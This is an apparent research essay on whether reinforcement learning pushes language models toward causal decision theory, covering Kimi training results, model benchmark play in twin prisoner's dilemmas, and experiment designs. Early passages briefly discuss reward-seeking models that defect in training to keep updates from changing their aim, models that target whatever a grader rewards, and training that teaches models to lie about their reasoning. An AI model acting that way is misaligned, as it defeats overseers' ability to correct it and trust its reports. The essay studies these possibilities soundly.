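A model that follows EDT can reason the same way. Suppose it knows that its copy cooperates half of the time in training, whatever the model does. Defecting is then worth 1 point on average and cooperating 0, so it defects. If it later meets a copy that makes the same move as it does 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2, so it cooperates. Training never penalises this model, because it makes CDT's choice in every training game. Only models that overestimate how much their choices in training reveal about the copy's choices would cooperate and lose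 reward. Mallen's third step therefore rules out some reward-seekers that follow EDT, but not those with accurate beliefs about their training.

The conclusion also depends on which reward the model seeks. Another March 2026 post from Redwood Research describes models that care about reward beyond the current episode, such as the reward of every model with the same weights. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, such a model could cooperate while following CDT, because it would value its copy's reward as well as its own. It might still defect in training to stop the updates from changing its aim. The post suggests that training may only weakly discourage such aims.

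Models also may not seek reward at all. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that models with aims of this general kind will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model attributes it to the request and doesn't carry it elsewhere. Oak suggests a similar defence against the Kimi effect, telling the model to use CDT in the training games and leaving the instruction out afterwards. Oak warns that this could backfire by producing more defection for the program to reinforce.

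### Why stronger models lean away from CDT

The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't generally make models endorse CDT. If it did, one might expect the most heavily trained models to endorse CDT most. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT, and credits Oesterheld and colleagues with establishing this trend in 2025. When models can name any theory, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could in the Kimi note, the strongest ones choose FDT.

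One of DTBench's developers thought the trend showed that companies don't yet do much of the multi-agent training that would favour CDT. The Kimi result is consistent with this, since 70 steps were enough to change a model's stated views. Another commenter suggested that companies want copies of a model to coordinate, and that training for this might push models towards FDT, by accident or on purpose. Someone else doubted that commercial pressure would go that far, because a company might need only the kind of agent that a follower of CDT would choose to build. Such an agent could cooperate with its copies without accepting EDT or FDT in general.

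Other explanations concern what the models are reporting. One commenter argued that a language model contains many possible characters with different views and tends to say what it expects the user to want. FDT is obscure, and people who bring it up usually like it, so a model that is better at guessing who is asking would endorse FDT more often, regardless of how it played in a game. This could explain answers to a question that mentions FDT, but the note's question was only which decision theory is correct. Another commenter suggested that training might reward CDT's choices and also teach models to lie about their theory.

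The trend also doesn't clearly distinguish a preference for EDT from one for FDT. DTBench scores answers as agreeing with EDT or CDT, and FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem and twin prisoner's dilemmas, so a model that prefers FDT will often appear to favour EDT. One of the benchmark's developers wants to add a measure of updatelessness, as in UDT, but said that this wasn't yet a priority.

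### How models play

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour rather than opinions by having nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and took ten samples for each setting. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

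CDT recommends defecting at every level of similarity, while EDT's threshold for cooperating depends on what the percentage means. If it is the chance that the two players make the same move, the threshold with a prize of 2 is 75%, as before. But the models that took similarity into account most often assumed that a player who didn't copy them would defect, which lowers the threshold to 50%.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the total for both players. At high similarity, up to 96% of it appealed to superrationality, the idea that players who reason identically should choose the option that is best if they all choose it. This suggests that the models weren't cooperating out of concern for the other player.

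Two models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as a CDT agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at 80% similarity but always defected at higher similarity. This drop disappeared when the prompt attributed the similarity score to a test.

In a further experiment with five models, the prompt sometimes said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score isn't evidence about how the other player will choose, so EDT gives no reason to cooperate because of it. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally ignored the random scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A model can therefore make EDT's choice because a prompt contains the word "similarity", without working out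 whether the score is evidence about the other player's choice.

Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which models cooperated when they expected the other player to reason as they did. Whether both players were the same model mattered less. In a test of CDT, the experimenter therefore has to find out what a model infers from being told that it faces a copy.

Models' behaviour in ordinary games varies even more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best predictor of a model's rate was the company that made it. Between generations, the rate fell 33-fold for OpenAI's models and rose sevenfold for Google's, so cooperation shows no obvious trend like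 the one in stated views.

However, these results can't show which decision theory a model follows, because CDT can also recommend cooperating in a repeated game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when there was no later round to influence, and a follower of CDT might do the same.

Kimi K2.6's stated views and its behaviour in the training games both moved towards causal decision theory, but nobody has reported how the trained model plays against partners that are more or less similar to it.

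### What a good before-and-after test needs

Repeating that similarity experiment with the trained Kimi would be a good start. A model that had come to follow causal decision theory would defect at every level of similarity. A model that had only learned to defect against exact copies might defect at 100% and still cooperate at 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed that pattern without any such training, so the experimenter has to test the same model before and after training.

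The test should also include problems in which the possible lessons of training lead to different choices. One is the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor watches the player choose and only then fills the box:

| What the model learned | Prediction made before the choice | Box filled after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A habit limited to the training games | Same choice as before training | Same choice as before training |
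| Take whatever pays more for each possible content of the box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | Both boxes | One box |
| An aim of scoring well | Whatever it expects the grader to reward | Whatever it expects the grader to reward |

The experimenter can detect the last possibility by varying what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. The tests should also include Parfit's hitchhiker and the smoking lesion, because FDT and EDT disagree about them. One commenter predicted that training on Parfit's hitchhiker would also make a model more favourable to CDT, but nobody seems to have tested this.

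The experimenter needs to measure a model's beliefs separately from its choices. Before each game, the experimenter could ask the model how likely its copy is to cooperate if the model cooperates, and how likely if the model defects. If the model answers 95% and 5%, EDT recommends cooperating whether the prize is 2 or 10, so a model that defects is disregarding the correlation, as CDT recommends. If it answers 50% both times, EDT and CDT both recommend defecting, and training may have changed the model's beliefs about its copies without changing its decision theory.

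Comparing Kimi before and after training can't show which feature of the training mattered. To find that out, the experimenter needs to train other models for the same number of steps. One model could play the same games against an unrelated program whose moves are independent of the model's, so that CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defection. If this model's support for CDT rose as much as Kimi's, a general association between CDT and defecting would explain the result. Another model could play against copies of itself for team rewards, to test whether learning to cooperate reduces support for CDT.

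Finally, the experimenter should repeat the training several times. A thousand samples from one trained model show how often that model endorses CDT, but not how often the same training would produce a model like it. The note mentions an earlier run with broadly similar results, but the author changed the environments partway through that run.

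## How much behaviour can show about a learner's decision theory

A model's choices can reveal its decision theory only if the theories recommend different choices. The table shows what four theories recommend, given the payoffs from earlier sections. Both predictors fill the box before the player chooses. EDT's recommendations are for a player who expects to make the same choice every time, doesn't yet know which, and hasn't noticed any craving to smoke.

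| Problem | CDT | EDT | Ratificationism | Policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, action-reading predictor, 90% accurate | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, policy-reading predictor | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Stable only at 2/3 Aleppo | Aleppo | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | Aleppo with probability 2/3 |
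| Coordination game | a, if the other player's chance of choosing a is above 1/3 | a | Always a; always b; a with probability 1/3 | Always a |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy with its own random numbers | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |

EDT and ratificationism imply the same choices for a player who knows its own policy, much as Huttegger's deliberators come to agree with CDT. An experimenter testing for EDT therefore has to know how well the learner can predict its own choices.

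### Which problems separate which theories

In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one. A learner that finds this policy isn't following the version of EDT in the table, which always goes to Aleppo and earns 5, but its success is no evidence for policy optimisation over ratificationism. Bell and colleagues made the payoffs unequal to distinguish learning from the even mixing of a softmax learner at high temperature. Even mixing earns 6.25, close to the best possible 6.67, so the experimenter should look at the action probabilities as well as the score.

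In the coordination game, a learner that settles on b isn't following policy optimisation or EDT, but one that settles on a could be following any of the four theories.

Three problems are enough to give each theory a different pattern:

- CDT takes both boxes against both predictors and smokes.
- EDT takes one box against both predictors and abstains.
- Ratificationism takes one box against the action-reading predictor, takes both against the policy-reading one, and smokes.
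- Policy optimisation takes one box against both predictors and smokes.

No two of the six problems would do this. The prisoner's dilemma divides the theories in the same way as the policy-reading predictor, so adding it would test whether a pattern carries over to a new problem but wouldn't separate any more theories.

A match on three problems is also weak evidence by itself. Four of the eight possible patterns belong to a theory, so a learner that chose at random would match some theory half the time. Kundu and colleagues give a similar baseline for a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, on which two random answerers would agree about 34% of the time.

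### Other reasons for taking one box

Suppose a learner smokes and takes one box against both predictors. Policy optimisation explains this pattern, but a learner that follows CDT could also behave this way if it had suitable values or beliefs.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists the conditions a situation must meet to count as Newcomb's problem. Several exclude other motives for one-boxing. The player must care only about the money they win themselves in this episode. If the player also wants to influence a later prediction, or wants another player to do well, CDT may recommend one-boxing.

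A player might also dislike taking both boxes. With 5 in the transparent box, a follower of CDT whose dislike is worth 6 would take only one. The experimenter can test for this by putting more in the transparent box. At 7, this player would take both, while a follower of EDT facing a 90% predictor would still take one and would switch only above 8.

A dislike worth 8 would produce the same switching point as EDT. But if the predictor's accuracy falls to 70%, EDT's switching point falls to 4, while the one produced by the dislike stays at 8. Changing the payoffs and the accuracy together can therefore rule out any fixed dislike, though not one that depends on the predictor's accuracy.

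Neal also argues that only a predictor that simulates the player's thoughts could be almost perfectly accurate. The simulated player could not tell that they were in a simulation, so CDT would recommend taking one box. Neal thinks taking both boxes, as CDT recommends, is rational against realistic predictors that rely on statistical patterns.

If Neal is right, one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is poor evidence for EDT. A weaker predictor would make a better test, and EDT still recommends one box at an accuracy of 60% when the boxes contain $1,000 and $1,000,000. This helps less with software. Anyone with a copy of a program can run it, so the program might reasonably suspect that it is in a simulation even when the predictor isn't very accurate.

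### CDT with beliefs about being simulated

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the simulation argument extends. In one of their examples, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random, and on tails, it simulates the player and copies the result, so it is right 75% of the time.

More generally, suppose the predictor runs a simulation with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random, so that its accuracy is (1 + s)/2. There is one real player and, on average, s simulated ones. Thirding therefore gives the player a probability of s/(1 + s) of being simulated. As before, one-boxing gains 10 if the player is simulated and loses 5 otherwise:

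> CDT's gain from one-boxing = [10s − 5] / (1 + s)

This is positive when s is above one half, or accuracy is above 75%. Policy optimisation switches to one box at the same accuracy. Halving would give a lower probability of being simulated, s/2, so CDT would take both boxes until accuracy passed about 83%. At 80%, a halver would take both boxes and average 7, whereas always taking one box averages 8.

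Cooper and colleagues prove that this agreement is general. Suppose parts of the environment, such as predictors or similar players, respond to the agent's policy, and their responses are differentiable, meaning that they have no jumps or sharp corners. Then CDT accepts every optimal policy, given suitable beliefs about which of these parts the agent might be. The parts needn't run real simulations. Roughly, the more strongly a part responds to the agent's policy, the more weight the agent gives to being that part.

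The match with policy optimisation is still incomplete. As in the problems with forgetful agents, CDT can also accept bad policies, because it rejects a policy only if a small shift would give a first-order improvement. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Theodora has to decide twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. CDT accepts three policies for Dorothea:

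| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available and the middle one is the worst. CDT accepts the worst policy because the slope is zero there, just as it is at the best one.

The match can also fail entirely if the environment responds abruptly to the policy. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which, whatever reasonable beliefs of this kind the agent holds, CDT rejects the only optimal policy. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't occur. Their positive results also require the agent and its copies to randomise independently, so the results don't cover copies that share a random seed.

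Cooper and colleagues asked whether suitable beliefs exist, and didn't claim that any actual learner has them. But because such beliefs exist, one-boxing has another possible explanation. The same beliefs can also make a follower of CDT cooperate with a copy, so observing both behaviours doesn't rule this explanation out.

### Why more observations may not help

An agent's choice depends at least on its decision theory, its subjective model of the world and its values, none of which an observer can see directly. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) represents the first two as separate variables. An observer who sees only choices can explain the same choices with a different decision theory by changing the beliefs or values they attribute to the agent.

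Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They were studying programs that try to infer what people want from what people do. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. A learner that always takes one box could have any of these combinations:

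| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| EDT | The money |
| CDT | The money, minus 6 for taking both boxes |
| Always take one box, whatever the reward function | Anything |
| Choose the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking one box, 0 for taking both |
| Choose the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking one box, 0 for taking both |

The last three rows apply Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" pairs to Newcomb's problem. Their theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent in more situations wouldn't help.

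Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that these are close to the simplest possible. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that explains a policy can generate that policy, and a short program can then turn the policy into any of the last three rows. Simplicity doesn't separate an agent from its opposite either, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational.

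This is less of a problem for a Q-learner than for a person, because a programmer wrote the Q-learner's reward function and update rule, and anyone can read them. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that the true description of a person is more complicated than the degenerate ones also relies on the many details of human biases. But the problem returns for a trained network, which may have learned an objective different from its training reward.

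Even if we assume that a learner is a planner, a lot remains open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks what an observer can predict about an AI system's choices outside training. It assumes that the system chooses the policy with the best effects according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training.

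In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the result. Two causal models fit all the training data, in which the first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. The system is then asked about patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one value:

| | First treatment works | Second treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, under either model | 40% | 60% |
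| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

The system chooses the second treatment in training whichever model it has, so its behaviour there doesn't show what it would choose for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing a system in several altered environments narrows down what it might choose. But if the system knows only that some mechanism has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any choice. Their analysis assumes a causal planner, so it can't test whether a system follows CDT. Not knowing how the system plans would make its choices even harder to predict.

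### Changing what connects the choice to the box

Observing more behaviour helps most when the experimenter changes one causal connection at a time. MacDermott and colleagues provide a way to describe such changes. In their mechanised causal graphs, every ordinary variable has a second variable attached, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. For Newcomb's problem, the arrows are:

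> decision rule → decision → payoff
>
> decision rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction → payoff

EDT conditions on the decision, which is evidence about the decision rule and so about the prediction. CDT sets the decision from outside, which cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the decision, so the decision carries no information about the prediction. FDT sets the decision rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

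MacDermott and colleagues use graphs to classify six theories by what each conditions or intervenes on and whether it takes account of observations. The six theories lead to only four different sets of choices across Newcomb's problem, its version with two transparent boxes, and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, so some theories that the graphs distinguish lead to the same choices in all three problems.

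The graphs also suggest experiments. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can go left or right but slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of cheese. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left.

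One can use the same approach to compare decision theories in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the box's contents match the player's choice 90% of the time, and the experimenter lowers this to 60%. With payoffs of 0, 5, 10 and 15, this is below the 75% threshold, so a player whose theory takes the match into account should switch from one box to both. Whether a theory does so depends on what produces the match:

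| What produces the match | CDT | Ratificationism | Policy optimisation | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice itself, because someone fills the box afterwards | Switches | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| A predictor that knows the player's decision rule and random numbers | Never switches | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| A predictor that knows only the decision rule | Never switches | Never switches | Switches | Switches |
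| A gene that affects both the decision rule and the box | Never switches | Never switches | Never switches | Switches |

"Never switches" means the player takes both boxes before and after the change. In the third row, the 90% and 60% refer to players who always make the same choice. In the last row, EDT switches only if the player hasn't already detected the gene's influence.

These answers follow from the theories' definitions, and nobody seems to have run the full set of experiments. Given the earlier convergence results, a Q-learner that keeps exploring and eventually settles should match the ratificationist column. A player with a fixed habit of one-boxing, or one who dislikes taking both boxes as much as losing 6 in payoff, would take one box throughout and match none of the columns.

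But CDT with the right beliefs about simulation would match policy optimisation in all four rows. The coordination game could distinguish them if the learner starts out always choosing b, because policy optimisation recommends changing to a, whereas CDT with these beliefs can allow it to keep choosing b.

The learner must also have a chance to respond to each change. Kenton and colleagues note that a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually stays the same once training stops, so they count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the finished policy. For a Q-learner, the experimenter has to repeat the training under each mechanism, and the results describe how the algorithm learns. With a language model, the experimenter can describe the change in the prompt and test the finished model directly, but should also check that the model has understood what produces the match.

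### What looking inside adds

Researchers who can inspect a learner's internal states can also change them. Suppose they find a part of a network that seems to represent how likely the opaque box is to be full. They could check whether this estimate rises when the network evaluates taking one box. They could then hold the estimate constant and see whether the network takes both boxes.

If both things happened, the network would be using a connection between its choice and the box's contents. A network following EDT would do this, but so would one following CDT if it mistakenly believed that its choice fills the box. To distinguish the two, the researchers could tell the network that the box was filled before the choice and check whether its estimate still depends on the choice it is considering. The final choice alone would provide much less evidence.

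But inspection doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on simple logical tasks so they could check every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Researchers tested two different algorithms for XOR against a neural network by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the outputs. The outputs matched perfectly for both algorithms, and each algorithm could be matched to several different places in the network. Starting from the network instead, the researchers found many parts that could each do the whole task alone, and several consistent interpretations of the same part.

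*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that researchers studying a large network may find one computation behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. Behaviour that develops over many generated words is also hard to trace, such as when a language model reasons about Newcomb's problem before answering. Finding a calculation of E[U | a] in such a model wouldn't show that this calculation determines its choice.

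Evidence from a model's internals also depends partly on behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a sharp division between the two misleading, since researchers test a proposed mechanism by altering it and observing what the model does. Access to the internals lets them run many more experiments, but they still have to decide which explanations to compare.

### A useful summary or a further fact

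One view is that a decision theory is only a summary of how a learner behaves in some class of environments. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is legitimate to attribute beliefs and goals to a system if doing so helps predict its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever happens in a bear's brain. Similarly, "PPO is causal" is a good summary for ordinary training, despite the exception for shared random seeds.

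The opposing view is that which theory a learner follows depends on more than its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues mention a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. "The rock minimises the flow of water" summarises what the rock does, but it misdescribes the rock, which doesn't respond to the flow and wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Supporters of the summary view can answer that their class of environments should include wider pipes. For learners, they can likewise include environments with different predictors and even changes to the learner's internal states. The more such tests they include, the less the two views differ in practice. The remaining question is whether one explanation could be correct even if another passed every possible test equally well.

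Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic approach of accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. They also consider stricter criteria for people who think an explanation should be unique. The pragmatic approach seems better for decision theories. If policy optimisation and CDT with beliefs about simulation make the same predictions about every choice by a particular network and every intervention on it, calling one of them the network's real theory adds no predictions.

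But two explanations that agree on all the evidence so far may still disagree about the next experiment. If so, there is a fact to discover, and it can matter a great deal. For example, the two networks trained only on problems like the exam behaved alike until they faced Newcomb's problem.

Q-learning has no step that distinguishes evidence from causes, so a decision theory can only summarise the choices the algorithm learns to make. A trained network could have more structure, with separate parts that represent its values, its beliefs and how it compares actions. To show that the network follows EDT in this stronger sense, researchers would have to change its beliefs about why choices and predictions match, without changing its values, and find that its choices change in the way EDT predicts and CDT doesn't.
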